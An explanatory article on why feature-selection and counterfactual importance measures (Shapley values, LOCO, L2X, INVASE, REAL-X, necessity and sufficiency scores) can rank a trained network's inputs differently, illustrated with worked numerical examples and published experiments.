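# Why feature selection and counterfactual measures can disagree about a network's most important input

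## Two questions about which input matters most

In machine learning, feature importance measures how much each input of a predictive model matters. A rejected loan applicant may want importance scores to learn what counted against her, and a biologist may want them to decide which genes to test next. Two families of methods produce these scores. Feature-selection methods come from statistics and favour inputs that allow good predictions. Counterfactual measures come from the study of causes and score an input by what the output would have been if that input had been different. The two kinds of method can rank different inputs first for the same trained neural network, even with unlimited data and exact calculation.

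### A fixed function and the data around it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs lie close to known answers. When training is over the weights no longer move, and what remains is a fixed function, f, which returns the same output whenever it receives the same inputs. A network that estimates house prices might receive floor area, number of rooms and distance to the nearest station, and return a price. Those three variables are its inputs, or features, and the true price is the target, Y. (Researchers who study language models also use "feature" for a variable inside the network.)

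The function alone does not show which houses exist. That information is in the joint distribution of inputs and target, which describes how often each combination of values occurs. Large houses usually have many rooms, so floor area and number of rooms carry some of the same information about the price. This overlap is called redundancy. If the network's owner uses it in a city of converted lofts, where a large home often has a single room, f stays the same but the joint distribution changes. Any importance score that depends on the joint distribution can then change too.

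A ranking shows the order of the inputs' scores but not the size of the gaps between them. Scores of 0.41, 0.40 and 0.02 produce the same ranking as scores of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.02, so a change in which input ranks first may reflect a large difference in scores or a very small one.

### Keeping an input and changing an input

Feature selection means choosing a small set of inputs that predicts the target well, or scoring inputs for that purpose. An analyst allowed only one fact about each house would choose the one that best predicts the price, which might be floor area. The analyst makes this choice without changing any house or its record.

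An intervention sets an input to a chosen value instead of observing it, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(X = x). A buyer who sees that a house has eight rooms will also expect a large floor area, but if a clerk changes only the rooms field in a house's record to "8", the floor area stays the same.

A counterfactual supposes that something about a particular case had been different. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an if-then statement in which the "if" part is untrue or never happened and the "then" part describes the potential outcome. An example is "If this house had had eight rooms, the network would have returned a higher price."

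A counterfactual statement is incomplete until it specifies what stays fixed, and sometimes that choice decides the answer. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, describe an imaginary bank that checks only men's credit scores and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and gets no loan. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her score and rejected her for it. If her score had been good, the bank would still have rejected her without checking it. Neither change alters the outcome on its own, so a simple what-if test identifies neither gender nor credit as a cause. The result changes if we also hold fixed the fact that Alice never failed a credit check. A man who had failed no check would have received the loan, so gender is then identified as the cause, as most people would expect.

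Two questions about a trained network follow from these definitions:

- Which input would one keep in order to predict?
- Which input, if changed, would change the output?

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *Rule of Thumb*. They write that most explanation methods look for inputs that change a system's output when altered. Their own method looks for the inputs whose values are most useful for predicting what the system will do.

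### Three inputs and two winners

A small example is enough to separate the two questions. Suppose a network receives three inputs, X1, X2 and X3, each with mean 0 and variance 1. X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9, and X3 is independent of both. The network computes

f = X1 + X2 + 1.5·X3

and the target equals f. There is no fitting error, and predicting the target is the same task as predicting the network's output. The variance of f is 1 + 1 + 2.25 from the three inputs separately, plus 2 × 0.9 from the correlation between X1 and X2, which makes 6.05.

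Take prediction first. The covariance of X1 with f is 1.9, of which 1 comes from X1 itself and 0.9 from its correlation with X2. The best linear prediction of f from X1 alone is therefore 1.9·X1, and it explains 1.9² = 3.61 of the 6.05, or 60 per cent. X2 does equally well. X3 has a covariance of 1.5 with f and explains 2.25, or 37 per cent. Someone who may keep a single input should keep X1 or X2, and a coin can decide between them. (Scores that refit the model without an input, or that compare larger sets of inputs, need not produce this order.)

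When the inputs change one at a time, with the others held fixed, a one-unit rise in X1 or X2 moves f by 1, and a one-unit rise in X3 moves it by 1.5. Every input has variance 1, so one unit is one standard deviation for each, and X3's larger effect does not come from the choice of scale.

| Input | Share of the variance of f that the input explains alone | Change in f when the input rises by one unit and the others stay fixed |
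|---|---|---|
| X1 | 60% | 1 |
| X2 | 60% | 1 |
| X3 | 37% | 1.5 |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because X1 and X2 explain much of the same variance. Both columns are exact, so a larger sample or a better algorithm would not make them agree.

The same numbers show how observing an input differs from setting it. If the inputs follow a joint normal distribution, an observer who learns that X1 = 1 should expect X2 to be 0.9 and f to be 1.9. If someone instead sets X1 to 1 and leaves X2 alone, X2 keeps its average of 0 and the expected value of f is 1. For X3 = 1, the expected value of f is 1.5 either way. X1 therefore ranks above X3 for someone observing the inputs but below it for someone setting them.

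### One formula for both questions

Some scores do not belong to either question until the analyst has made a further choice. The best known is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides the earnings of a team among its members. Each member receives his or her contribution averaged over all orders in which the members could have joined. For a network with M inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

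φ(i) = (1/M!) · Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all M! orders, S is the set of inputs that come before i in the order, and v(S) is a number that the analyst attaches to each set of inputs. The formula is silent on how to choose v.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows why the choice matters, using a network that has two inputs and returns the first, so f = X1. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the data the two are always equal. In the case to be explained, both inputs are 1. Before either input is known, the expected output is 1/2.

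- Let v(S) be the expected output after one has observed the inputs in S. Observing X2 = 1 reveals that the output is 1, so X2 contributes 1/2 if it comes before X1 and nothing if it comes after. Its Shapley value is 1/4, and X1 also receives 1/4.
- Let v(S) be the expected output after one has set the inputs in S and drawn the rest from their usual distribution. Setting X2 has no effect on the output. X2 receives 0 and X1 receives the whole 1/2.

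Researchers call the first version observational (or conditional) and the second interventional. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends the interventional version for debugging and the conditional one for predictive importance, and warns that the two can differ widely when inputs correlate. Janzing and colleagues hold that only the interventional version captures what it means to drop an input. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the right version depends on the purpose, and they tested each on a task.

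For loans, they trained a simple model to predict default on data from the lender LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by both versions, then replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because the test and the interventional version both measure changes in f. Still, a rejected applicant needs the interventional ranking if she wants to know which features affected the model's prediction.

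Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and created an artificial drug response by summing the values of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, and adding noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that gives many inputs a weight of zero and tends to keep only a few from each correlated group. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it spreads credit across each correlated group, including genes that the Lasso had dropped.

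The two questions sometimes have the same answer. Rawal and colleagues compared their prediction-based scores with those of SHAP, a popular method built on Shapley values, for one person in a diabetes data set. The model, a random forest (an average over many decision trees), gave this person a 0.235 probability of diabetes. Both methods ranked glucose as the most important input, but age lowered the predicted probability according to the prediction-based scores and raised it according to SHAP.

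### Information in the data, effect in the network, effect in the world

Besides prediction and the network's response, "importance" can also mean an input's effect in the world, and leaving out this third meaning causes much confusion. Information in the data is what we learn about the target from an input's value. Effect in the network is the change in f when one input changes and the others stay the same. Effect in the world is the change that follows when a real variable changes and the variables it influences respond.

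Another experiment by Chen and colleagues uses real data to separate the information a feature carries from its effect in the network. They trained a linear model on a health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and deliberately left out body mass index. Because the model does not receive the index, changing its recorded value cannot change the output, so its interventional Shapley value is zero. Its observational value is nonzero because body mass index correlates with inputs that the model does use. Neither value can be used to determine whether losing weight would lengthen anyone's life. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents a software package for computing importance scores, also warns that a high score does not imply that the feature has a causal effect on the target.

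*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) makes the distinction precise by defining when an input has no importance. In the simplest statistical sense, an input X is irrelevant if it is independent of the target Y. It is functionally irrelevant if f never varies with X, whatever values the other inputs take, and causally irrelevant if the distribution of Y is the same under do(X = x) for every value x.

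A causal graph, in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect, helps to show how these can differ. Raskutti and colleagues use the chain X → M → Y. For example, X could be exercise, M fitness and Y resting pulse. A network that predicts pulse from fitness alone does not respond when someone edits the exercise entry and leaves fitness unchanged. Yet exercise is informative about pulse, and a person who exercises more will change her pulse by becoming fitter. Conversely, a network that diagnoses an infection from fever will return a different answer if someone enters a lower temperature, but a pill that lowers the temperature does not remove the infection, because the infection causes the fever.

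Randomised experiments reduce the difference between the two questions, but most training data don't come from them. Raskutti and colleagues show that, under standard conditions, if an experimenter assigns the value of X at random, X is independent of Y exactly when it has no effect on Y.

Writers use the word "causal" both for effects in the network and for effects in the world. Janzing and colleagues call the inputs causes of the output, but they mean only the inputs to the technical system, not the real features outside the computer. *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (2021) likewise treats f as part of a causal model, and assumes that no feature influences another. Urbaniak and colleagues instead require a causal model of how the data arose, and they fault common tools for treating predictive importance as causal responsibility. Shmueli and colleagues class even counterfactual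 explanations of a model as correlational, since the model learned its rule from correlations. They contrast the question of whether race affects the chance of a job interview, which concerns the world, with the statement that listing Python on a CV would have changed a model's prediction from rejection to invitation. That statement can be true of the model even if no employer cares about Python.

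In the three-input example, X1 and X2 are tied as the most informative inputs when each is considered alone, but X3 has the largest effect in the network. We can't tell which input has the largest effect in the real world, because that depends on whether X1 influences X2, X2 influences X1, or some outside cause drives both, and a correlation of 0.9 is compatible with all three.

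## What feature-selection methods rank

In the three-input example, X1 and X2 tied for first place on the assumption that an analyst would know only one input. If she has all three and must give one up, X3 is the most important to keep. Both problems are called feature selection, and selection methods often disagree because some score each input alone while others score it together with the rest.

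### Strong and weak relevance

In 1997 the computer scientists Ron Kohavi and George John gave definitions that separate the two problems. An input is strongly relevant if dropping it loses information about the target even when we keep every other input. It is weakly relevant if dropping it from the full set loses no information, but adding it to some smaller set gains some. An input that adds no information to any set is irrelevant.

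Suppose the price of a rectangular plot of land depends only on its area, and a network receives the plot's length, width and area. The length and width add nothing once the area is known, and the area can be calculated from them if it is missing. All three inputs are therefore weakly relevant and none is strongly relevant. An analyst who kept only strongly relevant inputs would discard all three.

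A Markov blanket (Judea Pearl's term) is a set of inputs that, once known, leaves the remaining inputs with no further information about the target. The area is a Markov blanket of the price. Length and width together also form one, but neither is enough alone. If the record also gives the area in square feet, there are two smallest blankets, one for each unit, and the data give no reason to prefer either. Every strongly relevant input belongs to every Markov blanket, so the smallest blankets can differ only in their weakly relevant inputs.

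In a causal graph, a target's Markov blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The best set for predicting an infection can therefore include fever, although fever is only an effect of the infection.

### Turning relevance into a score

In the three-input example every input is strongly relevant, so these definitions don't produce a ranking. For that we need numbers. One common choice is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

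I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log [p(x, y) / (p(x)·p(y))]

It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and learning the result of a fair coin toss is worth one bit. Let X−j stand for all inputs except Xj. Raskutti and colleagues set out the main scores as follows:

- Marginal relevance is I(Xj; Y), the information that Xj gives about the target on its own.
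- Conditional relevance is I(Xj; Y | X−j), the information that Xj adds for someone who has all the other inputs. It is above zero exactly when Xj is strongly relevant.
- Leave-one-out importance, or LOCO (for "leave one covariate out"), is R*(without Xj) − R*(with all inputs), where R* is the lowest expected error that any model of a given family can reach.

Neither marginal nor conditional relevance implies the other. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two independent fair coins and a target that is 1 when the coins differ. Each coin has a marginal relevance of zero and a conditional relevance of one bit. The paper also gives an opposite example, in which the target equals X1 and X2 is a slightly noisy copy of X1. X2 predicts the target well alone but adds nothing once X1 is available. A doctor might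 use marginal relevance to find which biomarkers are associated with a disease, and conditional relevance to find which ones she must measure to predict it as well as possible.

Leave-one-out importance is usually used as a proxy for conditional relevance, but the two can differ. Raskutti and colleagues take an X1 spread evenly between −1 and 1, set X2 = X1², and let the target equal X2. X2 adds no information once X1 is known, so its conditional relevance is zero. But if the analyst fits only linear models, removing X2 makes the prediction much worse, because no linear function of X1 reproduces X1². The choice of error measure can also cause a difference. Under squared error, the best prediction is the target's average given the inputs, so an input that affects only the target's spread has zero leave-one-out importance.

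The same authors match common methods to the scores they aim at:

| Method | Aim | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation screening | Marginal relevance | Misses some nonlinear relations: if X is standard normal and Y = X², the correlation is zero |
| Mutual-information screening | Marginal relevance | None in principle, though the analyst must estimate the information from data |
| Lasso | Conditional relevance | Needs a linear relation with few relevant inputs, and limits on their correlation |
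| Knockoffs | Conditional relevance | Needs correctly constructed copies of the inputs |
| LOCO | Leave-one-out importance | Depends on the family of models and on the measure of error |

Knockoffs are artificial copies of the inputs, built so that swapping an input with its copy leaves the joint distribution of inputs and copies unchanged, and so that the copies add no information about the target beyond what the real inputs provide. The analyst keeps only the inputs that score clearly higher than their copies. If the copies are valid, the expected share of false selections stays below a limit she sets in advance. This guarantee applies to the list as a whole and doesn't show which input on it is most important.

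### The three-input example under each score

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, define the predictive value v(S) of a set of inputs S as how much the lowest achievable error falls when a model can use S instead of guessing a constant. With squared error, v(S) is the variance in the target that S explains. If we assume the inputs are jointly normal, we can use this definition to calculate the scores for f = X1 + X2 + 1.5·X3.

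All three inputs together explain the full 6.05. Without X1, the best model explains 5.86, a loss of 0.19. The loss is small because X2 already predicts most of X1, and the part it doesn't predict has a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Without X3, the loss is 2.25. The Shapley value averages an input's contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be added to the model. X1 contributes 3.61 if it is added before X2 and 0.19 if it is added after, which averages to 1.9. X3 is independent of the others, so it contributes 2.25 in any order.

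| Input | Variance explained alone | Loss when left out | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.90 |
| X2 | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.90 |
| X3 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

X3 comes last when each input is scored alone and first under the other two scores, although none of these scores involves changing an input's value. The best pair is X3 with either X1 or X2, which explains 5.86 of 6.05, or 97 per cent. X1 and X2 score highest alone but are the worst pair, explaining only 3.8, or 63 per cent.

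Stepwise removal can discard the input that had the highest leave-one-out score at the start. Suppose an analyst removes inputs one at a time, always choosing the one with the lowest current score. She can start with either X1 or X2. If she removes X1, the scores become 2.25 for X3 and 3.61 for X2, so she next removes X3, which had the highest score at the start, and is left with X2.

Even a single method can rank the same inputs differently on the same data when its settings change. The Lasso minimises half the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights. At λ = 1.6, it gives X1 and X2 weights of 0.16 each and drops X3. At λ = 0.5, the weights are 0.74, 0.74 and 1.00, so X3 ranks first. The ranking changes at a λ of about 1.06.

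The target in this example has no noise, so once two of the inputs are known, the third determines the output exactly. Because the output is continuous, each input's conditional relevance in bits is infinite, and all three tie. Adding noise of variance 1 to the target makes the values finite, and X3 ranks first with 0.85 bits, compared with 0.13 bits each for X1 and X2.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tie the choice of score to the decision at hand. Marginal importance suits someone who wants a cheap measurement to use by itself, and conditional importance suits someone deciding whether to pay for one more. They recommend Shapley shares for dividing credit among correlated measurements that capture the same thing. In their example, the target is Z·W plus noise, with Z and W independent, and a third input Q is a proxy for Z. Q predicts nothing alone and adds nothing when Z and W are present, but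 it still receives a positive Shapley share because it helps in the orders where it is added after W and before Z. With a correlation of 0.9 between Q and Z, Q's share is 0.135 out of a total of 1.

With real data, estimation error adds to these differences in definition. Raskutti and colleagues simulated targets that depended on pairs of nearly identical inputs, and they also included inputs of pure noise. Under LOCO, both inputs in each pair scored near zero because either could replace the other. The noise inputs scored about as high, so the top-ranked input could easily have been noise.

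Ewald and colleagues used a random forest to predict the daily number of bicycle rentals in a dataset covering 731 days. They ranked the inputs by LOCO, which trains a new model without the input, and by permutation importance, which shuffles the input's values and measures how much the existing model's error rises. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the records began were in the top six of both rankings, but in different orders.

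### Where the trained network comes in

*xplainfi* separates three things that an importance score can describe: one fitted model, the learning procedure that produced it, and the process that generated the data. Marginal and conditional relevance describe the data-generating process. LOCO describes either that process or the learning procedure, depending on how well the refitted models perform. The formulas for these three measures don't include a particular trained network f. This is hard to see in the running example because its target equals f.

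An analyst can apply feature selection to a network by replacing the true target with the network's output and computing, for example, I(Xj; f(X)). The score then measures how well Xj predicts the output, but it may not reveal how the network computes that output. Raskutti and colleagues consider two inputs, X1 and X2, that are always equal. One function returns X2, and another returns the average of X1 and X2. Their outputs agree on every case that can occur, so every score based on the joint distribution of inputs and outputs is the same for both, even though only the second function uses X1.

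### Neural networks that select inputs

Testing every subset of inputs takes too long when there are hundreds of inputs, so researchers have trained neural networks to do the selecting. *Feature Importance Ranking for Deep Learning* (Wojtas and Chen, 2020) selects one subset for the whole data set. An "operator" network learns the task from many different subsets, and a "selector" network learns to predict the operator's average error on any subset. The selector's gradients then guide the search for the best subset of a fixed size and rank the inputs within it. On three artificial data sets with ten inputs each, at most four of them relevant, the method found the relevant inputs in all five splits of the data. The method trains on true labels, so it ranks inputs by their importance for the operator's task, not their importance to another network that the analyst wants to understand.

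Other selectors choose different inputs for each case. A network might recognise one patient's illness from a blood test and another's from an X-ray, and a single ranking for all patients would hide this. The first method of this kind was L2X ("learning to explain"), which Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, designed to explain an existing classifier. It works as follows:

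1. The user fixes k, the number of inputs to select for each case.
2. A selector network receives the whole case and returns a weight for every input.
3. The method draws k times at random, with heavier inputs more likely to come up. Repeats are possible, so the selection may hold fewer than k inputs. During training a smooth approximation replaces the random draw, because gradients cannot pass through an all-or-nothing choice.
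4. The method sets all other inputs to zero.
5. A predictor network receives what is left and returns a probability for each class.
6. Training adjusts both networks so that the predictor's probabilities match those of the classifier under explanation.

Training maximises the average of Σ P(y | x)·log g(y | selected inputs), where P is the classifier's probability for class y and g is the predictor's. Suppose the classifier gives a loan applicant a 0.9 probability of repaying. If the predictor returns 0.8 from the selected inputs, the sum is −0.36. If it returns 0.9, the sum is −0.33, the highest possible for this applicant. After training, the k inputs with the largest weights are the explanation. Explaining a new case takes one pass through the selector, whereas the usual approximation of SHAP needs thousands of evaluations of the classifier.

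Chen, Song and colleagues derive this objective as a lower bound on the mutual information between the selected inputs and the classifier's answer. The bound is exact only if the predictor has learned the true probability of each answer given the selected inputs. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives a stricter condition: the information-theoretic reading of L2X holds only if both the classifier and the predictor match the true conditional distributions.

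A fixed k forces the same number of inputs on easy and hard cases. Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, let the number vary. Their selector returns a separate probability for each input, and a random draw with that probability decides whether the input stays. A predictor network receives the inputs that stay, and a baseline network receives all of them. As Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write it, training maximises the average of

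log p(y | selected inputs) − log b(y | all inputs) − λ · (number of selected inputs)

where p and b are the predictor's and the baseline's probabilities for the target y. The last term is the sparsity penalty. Selecting one more input is worthwhile only if it raises the log-probability of the target by more than λ. The baseline term does not depend on the selection, so it does not alter which selection is best. It gives the training algorithm something to compare each random selection with, which makes the updates to the selector less erratic. Yoon and colleagues borrowed this "actor-critic" arrangement from reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from rewards for its actions.

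If INVASE returns a probability of 0.8 for a patient's glucose, the selector would include glucose in 80 per cent of random draws for that patient. The probability is not the chance that glucose caused the illness, or glucose's share of the prediction. It is also a poor guide to which input matters most, because an input that improves the objective by just over λ and one that improves it by ten times λ should both, ideally, receive a probability of 1.

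### True labels or another network's predictions

The original L2X needs no true labels. Chen, Song and colleagues train it on unlabelled cases and the classifier's output probabilities, and *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) likewise derives its objective with targets drawn from the fixed classifier. L2X's selections therefore concern that classifier's answers, although a second network has to imitate those answers.

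The meaning of an INVASE ranking depends on whether y comes from the data or from a trained model, since Jethani and colleagues' formulation allows either. If y is the recorded diagnosis, INVASE selects inputs that help its own predictor recover diagnoses. This calculation does not use a hospital's existing network, so the hospital could not learn from the ranking what its network relies on. If y is the network's prediction, the ranking does concern the network's outputs, but it has the same limits as any score that depends only on how inputs and outputs vary together.

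### Selections that give away the answer

Both methods train the selector and the predictor together, and Jethani and colleagues found that this allows the selector to pass the answer to the predictor through its choice of inputs. The selector has access to the whole case, so it can compute the answer itself, and the predictor can learn to use the choice of inputs instead of their values. For example, a selector could keep one particular pixel whenever an image shows a 7 and another whenever it shows a 4. The predictor could then identify the digit from which pixel was kept.

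They proved that the training objective rewards this. If the target is an exact function of the inputs, and there are at least as many inputs as classes, the best solution under a sparsity penalty selects at most one input per case. A trained network's predicted class is always an exact function of its inputs, so using its predictions as labels does not avoid the problem.

Their demonstration used MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits of 784 pixels each. For every method, they chose the setting with the fewest selected pixels that kept accuracy within five points of a model given the full image, which reached 97.8 per cent. With a single selected pixel, L2X scored 96.0 per cent. To check whether the selected pixels identified the digits, the researchers trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images with randomly hidden pixels. Because the hiding was random, EVAL-X could not learn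 to infer the digit from which pixels were hidden. Its accuracy with L2X's pixels was 11.4 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. INVASE's accuracy fell from 93.1 to 50.3 per cent in the same test.

The 11.4 per cent figure is probably rough, because EVAL-X hides each pixel with probability one half and so trains on images with about 390 visible pixels and almost never on images with only one. But the gap is too wide for this inaccuracy to explain. The top-ranked pixel in such an explanation may carry little information about the digit, and changing it might not affect the classifier.

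A selector trained on the same objective can also leave out an input that matters in every case. Jethani and colleagues generated data in which the sign of X11 decided which of two formulas produced the target. A selector can pick the inputs of the correct formula and leave out X11, because the predictor can use the selection itself to identify the formula. Across three data sets, L2X selected X11 in 24 to 62 per cent of cases, and INVASE selected it in 38 to 47 per cent. Jethani and colleagues compare X11 to troponin, a blood marker of heart damage whose level determines which scan a doctor should look at next.

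Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random selections, as EVAL-X does, and then trains the selector against that predictor. The predictor never learns from the selector's choices, so the two cannot develop a shared code. REAL-X included X11 in every case. On MNIST it scored 93.8 per cent by its own predictor and 86.7 per cent by EVAL-X. The drawback was that it selected some unnecessary inputs. On one of the artificial data sets, 10.7 per cent of its selections were irrelevant, against 1.3 per cent for INVASE. Two radiologists also ranked the methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had the best average rank, 1.08 out of four, and L2X had the worst, 3.57. However, the radiologists were judging medical usefulness, and a network could reach the same diagnosis from different pixels.

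Training the predictor on random selections removes its private code with the selector, but the selector can still inflate accuracy because it sees the whole case. Suppose the target is the majority of three independent fair votes. Any one vote, fixed in advance, predicts the majority 75 per cent of the time. A selector that sees all three votes can always show the predictor one that matches the majority. A predictor trained on random selections predicts whichever vote it receives, so it is now right every time, and the selector's choice accounts for the extra 25 percentage points.

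Panda, Kancheti and Balasubramanian (2021) argue in *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation* that mutual information need not capture causal strength. They drop the second network and train a selector to find the image patches whose removal most reduces the original classifier's ability to reproduce its own answer. The classifier's weights stay fixed, so it cannot learn a code. On images of the digits 3 and 8, with four patches selected, the classifier kept its original answer in 95.3 per cent of cases when it received only those patches, against 94.2 per cent for L2X. The advantage was larger on photographs of birds and trucks, at 60 against 51 per cent with a fifth of the pixels, but L2X's results there varied widely between runs. Removing a patch here means setting it to zero, and the classifier may never have been trained on such images. The selector also scores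 a patch by how changing it affects the output, rather than purely by what the patch predicts.

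## What counterfactual measures rank

Counterfactual measures rely on outcomes that did not happen. Doctors can never observe how a patient who had surgery would have done without it, but an analyst can change a trained network's input and run the network again. She still has to choose which change to make and in which cases, and these choices can alter the ranking of inputs.

### The network as a causal model

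A structural causal model is a list of variables, each with an equation that computes its value from the values of its causes. A trained network already has this form. Each unit in the first layer computes its value from the inputs, each later layer uses the layer before it, and the last layer returns the output. The analyst knows these equations exactly, because together they are f. The inputs have no equations unless she adds a model of how they influence one another. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) adds such a model to split an input's effect into direct and indirect parts. Without one, any input can change while the others stay the same.

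*Neural Network Attributions* (2019) uses this view to define the average causal effect of an input. For an input that is either 0 or 1, the effect on the output y is

E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)]

An input on a continuous scale has no single opposite value, so the effect of setting input i to the value v is

E[y | do(x_i = v)] − baseline

The baseline, as *Contrastive ACE* (2021) describes it, is the average output when the same input varies uniformly over a fixed interval.

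In the running example, f = X1 + X2 + 1.5·X3, suppose every input ranges from −2 to 2. The baseline is 0, and setting an input to 1 has an effect of 1 for X1, 1 for X2 and 1.5 for X3. If X3 ranges from 0 to 2 instead, its baseline rises to 1.5 and the effect of setting it to 1 falls to zero, so X3 drops from first place to last even though f has not changed. For classifiers, *Neural Network Attributions* suggests a neutral baseline, ideally a point on the decision boundary, where the classes are tied.

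*A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (Khademi and Honavar, 2020) estimates average effects without access to the network's equations. The method treats each input in turn as a medical treatment, reweights the records so that this input is no longer correlated with the others, and then models the output. An input scores zero if its estimated effect does not differ significantly from zero. Studies of patients must assume that no hidden variable influences both treatment and outcome. That assumption is safe here if the records contain every input, because a network's output depends on nothing else. But if two inputs always change together, no record shows what happens when one changes alone, and reweighting cannot supply the missing cases.

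An average can also hide an effect. If the output is 1 when two fair coins differ and 0 when they match, turning over either coin always changes the output, but each coin's average effect is zero because the increases and decreases cancel. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) relates its own causal measure to Sobol' indices, which divide the output's variance among inputs and combinations of inputs. Variance is never negative, so it cannot cancel in this way.

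### Necessity and sufficiency

Another way to avoid cancellation is to ask about causes case by case and then count. An input's value is a but-for cause of an output if changing that input alone would change the output. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, define two scores for an input x_j that has the value a when the output is y*:

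- Necessity: α = Pr(x_j = a is a cause of y* | x_j = a, y = y*)
- Sufficiency: β = Pr(y = y* | x_j ← a)

The arrow means an intervention, like do(x_j = a). The probabilities run over a set of contexts, which are the combinations of input values that the analyst decides to consider. If "cause" means but-for cause, the first formula becomes

α_CF = Pr((x_j ← a′ ⇒ y ≠ y*) | x_j = a, x_−j = b, y = y*)

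where b stands for the actual values of the other inputs and a′ for a different value of x_j. An input with two possible values has only one a′, so α_CF is 0 or 1 in any single case. Averaging it over cases gives the input's necessity.

Mothilal and colleagues argue that counterfactual explanations are meant to identify features that are necessary for a prediction, while SHAP and LIME are meant to identify features that are sufficient for it. LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the network's outputs on random variations of that case.

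### Two routes to one output

Suppose a network marks an email as spam if it comes from a blocked address (A), or if it contains a link (B) and comes from a stranger (C). Ten per cent of emails come from blocked addresses, 90 per cent contain a link and 90 per cent come from strangers, and these properties are independent. The network therefore marks 82.9 per cent of emails as spam.

An email from a blocked address is always spam, so the sufficiency of A is 1. An email with a link is spam unless its sender is neither blocked nor a stranger. The probability of such a sender is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the sufficiency of B is 0.91.

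We measure necessity only on emails that have the property and that the network marked as spam. Unblocking a blocked address stops an email from being marked as spam only if the email has no link or has a known sender, so the necessity of a blocked address is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Removing the link has this effect if the address is not blocked. Emails with a link that are marked as spam make up 0.819 of all emails, and those that also have an unblocked address make up 0.729, so the necessity of B, the link, is 0.729 / 0.819 ≈ 0.89.

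| Measure | A (blocked address) | B (link) |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Necessity | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| Average effect | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Mutual information with the output | 0.03 bits | 0.22 bits |

C has the same scores as B. Sufficiency ranks the blocked address first and necessity ranks it last, although both are counterfactual measures of the same function over the same emails. Mutual information, the selection score for an input used alone, agrees with necessity. Removing the link usually helps a spammer get past the filter more than changing address does, but blocking the address is the way to be certain of stopping a sender.

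The sufficiency scores make the inputs look more similar than they are. An input that the network ignores would have a necessity of 0 but a sufficiency of 0.83, because the output is spam that often anyway. The link's sufficiency of 0.91 is therefore only 0.08 higher than an irrelevant input's.

### Scores from generated counterfactuals

Networks with many continuous inputs have too many combinations to count this way. Researchers instead generate counterfactual examples, which are altered copies of a case that receive a different output. A well-known method by Wachter and colleagues minimises the gap between the copy's output and the desired one, plus a constant times the copy's distance from the original. The later method DiCE generates several copies at once and adds a reward for diversity among them.

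Mothilal and colleagues measure necessity by allowing the generator to change only x_j. If they request n copies for each of N cases, the score is the number of valid copies divided by n·N. For sufficiency they subtract two success rates:

sufficiency = (success rate when every input may change) − (success rate when x_j must stay as it was)

This is a much harder test than β. In the spam example, a generator that must keep the link can still make any email acceptable by changing the address and the sender, so the link's measured sufficiency is zero, although β is 0.91. β measures how often the output stays the same under ordinary variation in the other inputs, whereas the generator searches for a variation that changes it. This difference may help explain why the measured sufficiency of top-ranked inputs was close to zero on two of the paper's three data sets.

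Their third score counts how often each input changes across the generated copies. They average the count over different numbers of copies, typically from one to eight, and also over many cases to rank inputs for the whole model. For the spam filter, suppose the generator chooses equally often among the smallest sets of changes that work. Averaged over all spam, the blocked address changes in 12 per cent of copies and the link in 49 per cent. But for an email with all three properties, every copy changes the address and only half remove the link, so the address ranks first.

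The generator's settings affect these counts. In another example from Mothilal and colleagues, both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the output is 1 if 0.45·x1 + 0.1·x2 is at least 0.5. Both inputs equal 1 in the case to be explained. To change the output, x1 must fall by just over 0.11 or x2 by just over 0.5. A generator that minimizes the size of the change will therefore change x1. If its distance formula gives changes in x1 five times the weight of changes in x2, it will change x2 instead.

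The ranking also depends on the neighbourhood of values the analyst considers. Over the whole range from 0 to 1, 89 per cent of alternative values for x1 would change the output, compared with 50 per cent for x2. Within 0.3 of the original value, the figures are 63 per cent and zero. Within 0.1, both are zero, so the inputs tie.

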